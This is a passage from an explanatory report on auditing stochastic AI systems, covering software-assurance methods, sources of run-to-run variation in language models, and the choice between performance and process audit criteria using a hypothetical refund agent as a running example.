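# Auditing Stochastic AI Systems with Assurance Methods Built for Deterministic Software

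## What conventional software assurance assumes and where AI systems depart from it

Software assurance means showing, with evidence, that a program does what it should. Engineers developed its main methods for aircraft controls, railway signals, medical devices and other machinery whose failure can kill people. These methods suit programs that people write line by line and that always return the same output for the same input. AI systems built on machine learning instead get their behaviour from training on data, and many are stochastic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Companies also revise them every few weeks. Auditors of AI systems have inherited the older methods, some of which work better than others for these systems.

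### Audit, assurance, verification and validation

An audit is a structured, independent check of a system or organisation against criteria set beforehand. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) note that the subject of an audit can be a person, a department or a technical system, and that auditing assumes the auditor is operationally independent. They distinguish auditing from certification, in which a third party issues a document attesting to some level of achievement. A company can audit itself for internal purposes.

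Assurance means both justified confidence that a claim about a system is true and the work that produces this confidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for a numerical claim, for example that the system will show a certain harmful behaviour no more than once in a million demands. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, adds that the claim covers the system only within its defined scope and must hold throughout the system's life. An assurance case is the structured argument that links such a claim to its evidence.

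In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) define verification as comparing the real system's behaviour with its specification, and validation as establishing that the specification captures what the stakeholders want. Software can pass one of these checks and fail the other. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), investigators have attributed no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft to a failure of software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. But Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes involving MCAS, an automatic control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, among "system failures", in which components often work as their requirements prescribe and the requirements themselves may be wrong.

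### A conventional case, from requirement to release

A hypothetical online shop refunds any order within 30 days of delivery, and after that only if the goods were faulty. An ordinary program applies the 30-day rule.

The engineers start from a written requirement that the program must refuse an automatic refund when delivery was more than 30 days ago. They turn this into a design (a function that takes two dates and returns "approve" or "refuse") and then into code that subtracts one date from the other and compares the result with 30. A tester checks that the function returns "approve" for a delivery 30 days old and "refuse" for one 31 days old. Further tests check that the function works with the order database and the payment service, and finally that the whole program carries out the policy. Engineers draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design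 to code, and the right arm runs up through the tests, with each test opposite the requirement it checks. When every test passes, the shop freezes that version and releases it.

Aviation follows the same general process but with far more documentation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates it in the United States, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes a sequence that starts with requirements for the aircraft, each system and each item of hardware or software, continues with the item's design, and ends with verification of the item, system and aircraft, in that order. The usual standard for the software is DO-178C, published in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance.

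The avionics software standard DO-178C has five levels, A to E, and level A applies where a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident. At level A, according to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), every system requirement must be traceable forward through software requirements to source code and test cases, and every element of the code must be traceable back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works. Verification combines testing with review, in which people check the documents and code for correctness and completeness, and coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercised (Electronic Design, *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*). Outside aviation, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires a safety case that stays valid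 for the system's whole operating life.

Two tests are enough for the 30-day rule because a reviewer can read the comparison and see that day 400 takes the same path as day 31, so the tests confirm what the reviewer already understands. Bloomfield and Rushby quantify the value of this understanding. If a tester knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is about even. To support a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, as airliners require, the tester would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. A tester with strong prior grounds for believing that the design contains no faults can conclude from the same *n* hours that another 10*n* without failure are likely.

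### Four assumptions that AI systems break

Now the shop replaces its program with a customer-service agent, a language model with access to the order records and the payment service that replies to customers' messages and issues refunds. The requirement is that the agent issues no refund that the returns policy excludes.

The conventional process assumes that people can specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to derive the code from it. Developers don't derive neural networks this way. Kroll and Berzins call the specification of a machine-learning system implicit, because the developer chooses a data set and a training objective, and the behaviour follows from those. The FAA places the problem at the bottom of the V, where an engineer cannot trace the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to any higher requirement. A European regulatory report quoted by Zietsman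 states that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

The shop gives the agent written instructions, which are a specification of sorts, but they do not settle what happens when a customer writes that the kettle "never really worked for me". The rule against code without a requirement is even harder to satisfy, because nearly everything in a general-purpose language model is there without a requirement that called for it. Bloomfield and Rushby make it one of the main tasks of verification to show that such parts of an implementation do no unacceptable harm.

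Regulators have tried to adapt the V-model to machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, worked with the company Daedalean on a W-shaped version that adds steps for managing data and verifying the learning process. Some machine-learning systems already fit the older standards. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations of this up to level C, two levels below the most critical, for selected uses such as classifying runway signs.

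Conventional methods can also assure part of the shop's requirement. Ordinary code placed between the agent and the payment service can block every refund after day 30 that has no fault report attached, and an auditor can verify that code in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards, and they distinguish those that conventional engineering can assure from those that need machine learning to interpret the situation. Checking the date doesn't require machine learning, but checking whether the customer's message really describes a fault probably does, so the hard part of the requirement remains with the agent.

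Conventional testing also assumes that one run settles a case. Ordinary programs can vary too, through timing or accumulated state, but engineers treat this as a defect to remove or a condition to control. If the old program refuses a refund on day 31, running the test again gives no new information. A single refusal from the agent shows only that it can refuse, and the auditor needs to know how often it pays instead. A result on one case is also weak evidence about similar cases. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, contrasts machine learning with physical parts, where the continuity of physical phenomena lets engineers infer a great deal from a few samples. Engineers can infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but an auditor can't infer that an agent that refuses a late refund of $100 will also refuse one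 of $90.

Conventional assurance also assumes that the tested version is the deployed version. Neogi gives this match as an example of the evidence a safety claim needs. When an applicant modifies approved airborne software, the FAA expects an analysis of the change's impact and any new verification the analysis calls for. The FAA's roadmap applies the same principle to "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, so each new version goes through safety assurance. "Learning" AI keeps changing in operation, so no one can qualify each version, and the assurance has to address the learning itself. The shop's agent may well be "learned" AI, but the shop rents the model from a provider and does not control when the provider changes it.

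Last, the test bench has to represent use. Under DO-178C, integration tests check that software runs correctly on its target hardware, and the sensors feeding a flight computer have known ranges, whereas customers can type anything. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, statistical testing for even a modest target of one failure in a thousand requires a test harness that reproduces the real environment, enough tests, and cases sampled randomly from the operational profile, meaning the mix of situations the system meets in use. It also requires a correct oracle, which is whatever judges each result a success or a failure. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use, undermines the sampling, and for free-text messages the oracle is often another model or a person reading transcripts.

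### Four sources of variation

An auditor who sees the agent refund a request on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday has several possible causes to consider.

| Source | What differs between two runs | Does repeating an identical request reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | The random draw of each word | Yes |
| Numerical differences between server runs | Rounding, which depends on other users' traffic | Yes, if the repeats cover normal changes in server load |
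| Wording and context | The input, in ways that should not matter | No |
| Later updates | The model, or the software around it | Only if the repeats span the update |

Language models sample their output by design. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens; at zero it always picks the most likely one. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect on two older small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run of the same prompt produced a new text.

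Auditors cannot always turn sampling off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, warns that requests containing the setting still succeed but the setting has no effect, so a tester could record "temperature zero" in good faith and be wrong. OpenAI's interface returns an error instead. A user's forum post, *GPT-5 models*, quotes one stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1.

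Setting the temperature to zero, where that option is available, still does not make outputs repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced the cause to changes in batch size. Computers hold numbers to a limited precision and round as they add (with three digits of precision, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250), so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size varies with traffic, which no single user can see. The lab found the common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, to be incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time. The rounding usually makes no difference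 to the text, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different beginning.

To measure this, the lab ran 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero on a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. On a smaller model, this fix slowed a job from 26 seconds with the standard software to 55 with the lab's first version and 42 with a better one.

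A company that rents its model cannot apply the fix. Testing one prompt on one model shows the mechanism but not how often it matters, though other studies give some indication. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on standard tasks varied by up to 15% between runs under supposedly deterministic settings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of processor and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026) adds that reasoning models are affected most, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of intermediate text. These findings suggest that the refund agent's answers will be stable for plain requests and unstable for borderline ones, which interest an auditor most.

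Sensitivity to wording and context does not require randomness. A deterministic agent could always refuse "I want my money back for this kettle" and always approve "this kettle, I'd like a refund please". In the study of the two small models, altering the prompts at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama. This share counts any difference in text, whether a harmless synonym or a reversed decision, so it does not directly measure error rates.

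Updates change a model's behaviour over longer periods. *PromptResponse* also reports Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, close to the 50% that guessing would score if half the numbers were prime. The surrounding software changes too. According to OpenAI's change log, GPT-6.2 altered how one of the company's interfaces handles the field for top-level instructions, so a shop could move to the new model, leave its own instructions untouched and still get different behaviour. Staying on an old model works only while the provider keeps it running. OpenAI announced a shutdown date of August 10, 2026 for the model it lists as gpt-5.2-chat-latest.

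### Why a repeatable output can still be wrong

Removing variation from an AI system's outputs does not make them correct, though engineers used to deterministic software may want to do this first and then test as before. In the Feynman experiment, the 80 completions first diverged between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both true. If the model had got the birthplace wrong, the repaired software would have produced the same error 1,000 times. *GYROval* (2026) notes that determinism makes outputs reproducible but does not guarantee construct validity, which means measuring what one set out to measure.

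Suppose customers request excluded refunds in ten equally common phrasings, and a single token determines the agent's decision. With sampling on, the agent wrongly pays 10% of the time on nine of the phrasings and 60% of the time on the tenth, for an overall error rate of (9 × 10% + 60%) ÷ 10 = 15%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the likelier option, so the agent never pays on the nine and always pays on the tenth. The error rate falls to 10% and every output is repeatable, but a customer who finds the tenth phrasing gets paid every time, and testing only the other nine would not reveal the error.

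Evan Miller, whose analysis *GYROval* summarises, cautions against evaluating models at temperature zero. If the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, setting the temperature to zero turns each chance into either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances lean towards the high end, the average score can shift too, in Miller's example from 2/3 to 3/4. *M-GATE* defends temperature zero because it greatly reduces the variation between runs. Both can be right, because Miller's point concerns variance between questions, while *M-GATE*'s concerns variance between repeats of the same question. For an audit, it is better to test at the setting customers will encounter, because if the live agent samples its outputs, a test at temperature zero measures a different system from the one they use.

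### Three technical limits named in 2021

The best-known short list of technical obstacles to this kind of audit comes from Mökander and colleagues, who were writing about automated decision-making in general, from simple decision trees to deep neural networks. They listed opacity, agile development and the difference between the laboratory and real life, but not run-to-run variation.

Some researchers argue that opacity makes it hard to trace responsibility when harm occurs, and that a complex system is difficult to audit without disturbing it. They propose giving outside auditors privileged, secure access, though they concede that most auditing schemes at the time did not protect users' data from the auditors. Opacity also deprives auditors of the prior understanding that lets them draw broad conclusions from a few tests of conventional software. Access to the weights does not restore that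 understanding, since nobody can yet read a large network the way a reviewer reads a date comparison in code.

Agile development means building software in short cycles and revising the requirements along the way. This lets developers respond to customers' changing wishes, but it makes it harder to ensure that the software complies with requirements specified in advance. Mökander and colleagues suggest "living traceability", which takes snapshots of a program during development, but they accept that an audit cannot ensure the compliance of systems that do not exist yet. This problem predates machine learning and affects plenty of conventional software. Machine learning makes it worse because developers find out what works by repeatedly training and testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the resulting mismatch with DO-178C, under which a project passes through documented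 phases in order.

An automated system's behaviour depends on its data and context, so laboratory tests support only limited conclusions about how it will perform later. Mökander and colleagues proposed supplementing simulation with continuous auditing of live systems, including the controlled release of experimental features to collect data on their effects. They expected research to ease or transform all three limits in time.

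Stochastic output makes the limits harder to work around. After an update to the old refund program, an auditor could rerun the test suite and attribute any changed result to the update. With the agent, a changed result may be due to the update or to chance. To tell which, the auditor has to run both versions repeatedly, and the provider may already have withdrawn the old one.

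## Choosing between performance criteria, process criteria and both

An auditor who struggles to establish how the refund agent behaves can instead check how the shop builds and runs it. A performance criterion concerns what a system does, for example that the agent pays no more than 1% of the requests that the returns policy excludes. A process criterion concerns how people build, test, document and manage the system, for example that the shop tests each new version before release, keeps the results and names an employee who can switch the agent off. Most of the theory and evidence on choosing between them comes from regulators of food, buildings and chemical plants, who faced the choice long before AI auditors did.

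### The case for each position

The case for performance criteria is that wrong refunds cost the shop money however carefully its engineers worked, so the audit should look at the refunds. Government officials and researchers at a 2002 workshop also noted that performance standards leave firms free to find the cheapest solution and can accommodate new technology (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation*). For example, a limit of 1% still applies when the shop moves to another model, while a rule about how to write instructions for the old model may have become useless. The argument is stronger for AI than for conventional software because nobody can yet predict a network's behaviour from the way its developers trained it, so even a careful team can produce a bad agent.

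Process criteria can draw on the knowledge of the people who run a system, who often know where it is likely to fail, while a test covers only the situations its designer thought of. The shop's engineers may know that one courier sometimes records deliveries a week late, which leads the agent to pay refunds that the policy excludes. An outside auditor would probably not think to test for this. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that, in regulation generally, requiring firms to do their own planning leaves decisions with those who know most about the risks, and that managers are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Process criteria can also cover harms too rare to turn up in a test.

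Those who want both argue that each kind of evidence can partly fill a gap in the other. A test result applies to the version tested, while a record of good management gives some reason to trust the next version but does not show that any version works. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call process and outcomes "complementary but incomplete signals on system quality". The drawbacks are a longer audit and some risk of false confidence, since both kinds of evidence can miss the same problem, as when engineers who forget the courier in their list of hazards also leave the courier out of their tests.

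### When regulators choose results, methods or planning

Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's work into planning, acting and output, and classify regulation by the stage it targets. Performance-based regulation sets a result that firms must reach. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps. Management-based regulation requires firms to analyse their own hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct failures.

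For the refund agent, a performance rule would cap the rate of wrong payments. A technology rule might require a date check in ordinary code, and a management rule would require the shop to work out how the agent could make wrong payments and to maintain its own controls. Process criteria in an AI audit can be technology rules or management rules. A management rule lasts longer because the duty to look for hazards still applies when a change in technology makes a prescribed technique obsolete.

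Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among these instruments depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the result and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time. If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, any of the instruments could work. Performance rules are workable when measurement is cheap, and technology rules are workable when firms have similar operations and stable technology, because the regulator can then find one good solution for all of them. When results are hard to measure and firms differ, neither works well, and the case for regulating firms' planning is strongest.

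Meat processing fits that last description. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but plants must sometimes ship fresh meat before the results arrive, and contamination can vary widely within a single batch. Plants also differ greatly in their products and methods. In 1996 the USDA therefore issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

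Under HACCP, a plant charts each stage of production and identifies its hazards. It picks the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Staff check that production stays within the limits, find the cause of any breach, prevent a recurrence and keep records that inspectors can examine. The regulation requires all these steps but lets the plant choose the limits. An equivalent plan for the refund agent might treat the delivery-date lookup, the judgement about whether the goods were faulty and the payment itself as control points.

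The USDA added performance standards for levels of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning requirements. These standards would have been too weak on their own because inspectors could take only a limited number of samples. Coglianese and Lazer present this combination as a way for each instrument to offset the other's weaknesses, but they warn against adding too much. Inspectors cannot tell whether a plan is good enough if the planning rule is vague, but a very detailed rule removes the flexibility that justified it.

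In 2001 a US appeals court ruled that the USDA had exceeded its legal authority with the *Salmonella* standard, partly because the standard measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. If a shop rents the AI model behind its refund agent, a performance test of the agent similarly measures the shop's work and the model provider's together. The test can show that the agent pays too many wrong refunds, but not which company has to fix the problem.

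### Where performance standards run out

A performance standard needs something to measure. Participants at the 2002 workshop distinguished standards that rest on measurement, such as emissions from a chimney with a continuous monitor, from those that rest on prediction, such as the safety of a nuclear power plant. Engineers can't wait for enough reactor meltdowns to measure their rate, so they estimate it with computer models. Such models leave out some scenarios and depend on assumptions, for example about how people react to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm builds or interprets its model in a way that makes its design look safe.

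The same AI system can have some failures that are common enough to count in testing and others that are too rare. If the agent wrongly pays 2% of excluded requests, testing 1,000 such requests should produce about 20 errors for the auditor to count. If the agent reveals another customer's address once in a million conversations, 1,000 test conversations will almost certainly include no such errors. The auditor then has to predict the rate from other evidence, such as which records the agent can open and whether ordinary code restricts that access.

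Criteria also vary in precision. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule that plants beside a railway must not "obstruct visibility" with one that requires them to be at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but distance is only a stand-in for the regulator's goal of letting drivers see. "The agent treats customers fairly" and "the agent answers 95% of requests within a minute" differ in the same way. A company can also meet a precise criterion without achieving its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

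Participants also pointed out that conditions change after approval. Engineers may correctly predict that a sprinkler system will protect a building, but the system may no longer be adequate if the owner changes the building's use. Several participants thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of cases, but many conceded that little evidence supported such claims. Coglianese and colleagues found no systematic studies comparing performance standards with design or technology standards, despite asking the participants, searching the academic literature and appealing to an international mailing list.

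### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known case against performance rules comes from New Zealand, where thousands of homes let in rain. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the country replaced its prescriptive building rules with performance-based ones through the Building Act 1991 and a new code that took effect on 1 January 1993. The government hoped to encourage innovation and efficiency in construction. Under the new system, designers could follow officially accepted solutions or show in some other way that a building would meet the code.

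Water got into many of the new buildings and rotted their timber frames. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* puts the lowest estimate of the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of a year's national income. The highest, NZ$33 billion, assumes that 110,000 homes would need to be fixed or replaced at an average of $300,000 each. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports that many people regard the episode as a "canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation".

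Sources disagree about what the case proves. An article in the trade magazine Building Today argues that the code was sound because "not one leaky building complied" with it. That is close to true by definition, since a building that leaks can't comply with a code that requires it to keep water out. The argument supports the wording of the requirement but doesn't explain why so many buildings that broke it were built. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to how local authorities applied the rules, with too little feedback on what was going wrong. It also criticises policymakers for treating uncertainty as if it were a known risk, and for overestimating how well insurance and lawsuits would identify and price the main causes of leaks.

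According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the government replaced the failed system in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based. This suggests that policymakers blamed how the country had applied the approach, and perhaps how much freedom it gave builders, more than the idea of setting goals.

The delay before defects appeared is the important feature of the case for AI audits. An inspector has to judge a wall's design in advance because approval cannot wait ten years to see whether the wall leaks, and the leaks appear only after builders have repeated the same mistake thousands of times. Wrong refunds are much easier to catch, because an auditor can send the agent thousands of requests before release and compare its decisions with the policy. The leaky buildings are more like harms that build up slowly, such as customers learning over several months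 which stories persuade the agent to pay. A performance criterion for those harms needs early measurements from live use and someone with a duty to act on them, and that duty is a process criterion.

### When process checks become a ritual

Critics of process criteria fear that an organisation can satisfy them on paper. The accounting scholar Michael Power gave this worry its best-known form in *The Audit Society* (1997). According to Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023), Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. Mökander draws the fairly positive lesson that regular and transparent procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests, even when nobody can remove every risk. But comfort helps the people relying on an audit only if the system warrants it. Mökander also cites research warning that safety audits can become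 box-ticking, which wastes resources and can raise the risk of accidents by creating a false sense of security.

Coglianese and Lazer report that in the first years of HACCP, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates seafood, could inspect each fish processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of the inspections, that line was not running, so the inspector reviewed only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated them.

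The USDA had far more staff and kept inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they lacked the expertise in microbial contamination to judge whether a plant's plan was good, so they could check only whether the plant followed it. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 were fewer than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. Still, an incomplete hazard analysis is a serious failing in a system that depends on it, and years of daily inspection had not corrected the problem in these plants.

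A shop could fail in the same way if it wrote a plan for testing each version of its agent, followed the plan exactly and kept perfect records, but used a test set with no messages from lying customers. An auditor who checked only whether the shop followed its plan would find nothing wrong. The auditor also has to judge the test set, which requires knowing enough about how such agents fail.

Firms also have a motive to leave hazards off their lists. Coglianese and Lazer note that process rules are supposed to draw on a firm's knowledge of hazards the inspector doesn't know about, but the firm can also hide these hazards most easily. If the shop lists the late courier records as a hazard, it has to pay for a fix and accept blame if the fix fails. If it leaves them out, the auditor will probably never know.

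Assigning responsibility to a person is one of the easiest process criteria to satisfy on paper. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not determine what she was or whether their paths would meet. The human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was allegedly watching television on a phone. An auditor who checked only whether the company had assigned a human supervisor would have marked the criterion as met.

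### Whether required processes improve outcomes

A badly run process rule might still do some good, so the better test is whether harm falls. Coglianese and Lazer collected figures for three American programmes. After the USDA introduced HACCP, the share of meat samples containing *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from the seven foodborne bacteria that the national disease-control agency tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

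Federal rules require chemical companies to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process and to write operating procedures. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but does not require them to carry it out. Between 1990 and 1999, firms in the state cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41% and their toxic emissions by 87%.

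All the outcomes improved, but these are simple before-and-after comparisons, and Coglianese and Lazer say that the figures do not control for other causes. The chemical figures start in 1987, five years before the workplace safety regulator adopted its rule, so part of the fall may have come first. Other New England states without a comparable programme also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average, so it is hard to credit the Massachusetts law with the whole difference. The most direct evidence for process rules, the *Salmonella* figures, comes from a programme that used both kinds of criteria. The USDA combined HACCP with its limits on bacteria, so the figures cannot show whether planning, the limits or the two together caused the improvement.

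Studies of voluntary certification must also account for the possibility that well-run firms are more likely to apply. If certified factories have fewer injuries, certification may have made them safer, or they may have been safer already. A convincing study would compare the change in injuries after certification with the change over the same period in similar factories that stayed uncertified. Even a certificate that changes nothing can be useful evidence for an auditor if it reliably identifies better-run firms, but it cannot support the claim that requiring every firm to get one would reduce harm.

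AI research has not yet shown that a better development process causes better outcomes. Kim and colleagues built an assessment method that includes interviews with the people responsible for an AI system and a matrix for scoring both its development process and its results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method is usable and can uncover problems specific to a system. They did not try to show the causal link between process and outcomes, which they describe as a widely accepted premise that would take long-term studies across several fields to test.

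### How far the theory carries over to AI

Coglianese and Crum apply the theory of management-based regulation to AI. They argue that regulators should impose "leashes", which require companies to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. Politicians often call instead for "guardrails", which Coglianese and Crum take to mean fixed rules about design or results. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for such rules. For example, a ban on using race as an input may fail to stop discrimination, because a model can pick up the same pattern from postcodes.

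The argument is about regulating AI as a whole, and it is weaker when applied to a single system. Coglianese and Crum accept that it could be reasonable to make an AI-assisted car brake pass the same test as any other brake. They think performance tests are harder to apply to general-purpose models because people use those models for so many things. The refund agent falls between the two. Its underlying model can write poetry and code, but the shop uses it for one job, and the returns policy defines which refunds are wrong. An auditor can therefore write a performance criterion for that job without writing one that fits every chatbot.

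Frequent updates still make auditing difficult, but they do not by themselves favour process criteria over performance criteria. The auditor can require the shop to run a specified performance test on every new version, stop any release that fails and keep the results. This requirement is a process criterion that contains a performance criterion, much like the USDA's mixture of planning rules and limits on bacteria. Specifying the test prevents the shop from choosing an easy one, as it could under a plain duty to "test adequately".

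### The three-layer proposal

Many AI products involve at least two organisations, one that trains a general model and another that builds the product with it. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes audits at three layers, each carried out by independent outsiders working with the companies.

Governance audits examine the company that develops the model, and they mostly use process criteria. Auditors review how the company manages quality and risk, establish who is responsible for what, and create a record of the model's purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Of the three kinds of audit, this one needs the deepest access, including access to documents, premises and staff.

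Model audits examine the trained model before release and mostly use performance criteria. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least how well the model performs, how well it handles unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract private training data from it and how truthful it is. One truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, gives the model a percentage score on 817 questions in 38 subject areas. They caution that a high score does not show that the model will be truthful in a specialist field. Likewise, the shop could not use any of these tests to establish how often the model breaks a particular returns policy. Model auditors need access to the model's internals and training data but not to the company's wider organisation.

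Application audits examine a product built on the model, such as the refund agent. Auditors check that its purpose is legal and fits the model's intended uses, then assess its effects on people before release and continuously afterwards. Testing inputs and outputs is often enough, so these audits need the least access. Mökander and colleagues class them as performance-oriented, but that label is only partly accurate, because the auditor also checks that the company has a plan for monitoring the product and a procedure for handling failures.

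The audit layers are supposed to inform one another. If a model audit finds that the model is easily misled by false claims, the application auditor should check whether the shop took this into account. Records of the agent's mistakes should go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor should check that the developer uses them.

The proposal contains no full governance audit for companies that build on someone else's model, such as the shop. Mökander and colleagues considered adding one but decided it would be difficult in practice because so many scattered organisations build such products. Yet the shop writes the agent's instructions, gives it access to the payment service and decides how to respond when the provider updates the model. These decisions may affect refunds more than anything the provider's board does. An auditor hired by the shop can examine these decisions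 directly and should add process criteria for the shop itself.

The layers also differ in how long their findings stay current. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them (such as access controls and incident response) and of governance. They judge that findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain, followed by findings about technical systems and then governance. The leading companies were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures they cite, while committees and lines of authority change less often.

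These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and a durable finding can mislead. A finding that the shop has a sensible approval committee may stay true through five versions of the agent, but only because it depends so little on how any of them behaves. It would still be correct if the fourth version started paying every customer who mentions a lawyer. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the levels, at a higher total cost, so that controls at one level can expose or compensate for a weakness at another.

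### What "audit" and "assurance" cover

Some writers name the work according to the criteria it uses. Kim and colleagues, borrowing from business accounting, use "audit" for a check of outcomes that mostly takes place after deployment and looks for failures to comply. They reserve "assurance" for work that covers both outcomes and processes, runs throughout a system's life and aims to help the developer improve. They acknowledge that others use "audit" for all of this work. In the three-layer proposal, for example, a review of a company's management counts as an audit.

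The division between performance and process criteria can also be hidden within other terms. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024), in *Ethics-based AI auditing*, reviewed the academic literature and found that writers define ethical principles sometimes as processes and sometimes as outcomes. For example, an auditor could test an agent's fairness as an outcome, by comparing how often it refuses valid claims from different groups of customers, or as a process, by checking that every customer can appeal to a human. A shop could pass either check and fail the other.

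A buyer cannot tell from the title "audit report" or "assurance statement" what the auditor examined, so the criteria have to state it. Evidence that the shop tests its agent for wrongful refunds does not establish that the agent rarely pays them.

### A decision table

It is easier to choose criteria for each harm separately than for a whole system, because one system can cause both frequent, measurable harms and rare, hidden ones, which may call for different criteria. If a harm is too rare to test for and the company will not open its records, neither performance nor process criteria can support a claim about it, and the auditor should exclude that harm from the opinion and say so.

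| Question | Performance criteria suit the case if | Process criteria suit the case if | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the auditor measure the harm? | The auditor can reliably judge each result right or wrong | The only available measure is a doubtful stand-in, or the harm takes years to appear | Set a limit on wrong refunds, and check how the shop judges whether goods were faulty |
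| How rare is the harm? | It should appear several times in an affordable test | A test would probably show no cases even if the risk were unacceptable | Test for wrong refunds; for leaks of customers' data, examine access controls and the hazard analysis |
| How fast does the system change? | It stays fixed for the period the opinion covers, or someone can retest each version | New versions arrive faster than the auditor can return | Require the shop to run a set performance test on every version and stop any release that fails |
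| What access does the auditor have? | The auditor can send inputs and see outputs | The auditor can also read records, interview staff and watch the work | Use both for the shop, but test the rented model only through its outputs unless the provider grants more access |

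## What current laws and standards ask AI audits to check, and how those audits have gone

The laws that now require AI audits probably don't cover a shop's returns desk, so an auditor of the refund agent has to choose the criteria. For hiring software, large online platforms and the most powerful AI models, legislators have already chosen many of them. Most of the main regimes use process criteria, but they differ in who checks compliance.

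| Regime | Who checks | Against what | Kind of criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor, every year | Selection rates by sex and race, with no limit to meet | Performance | Enforcement began July 2023 |
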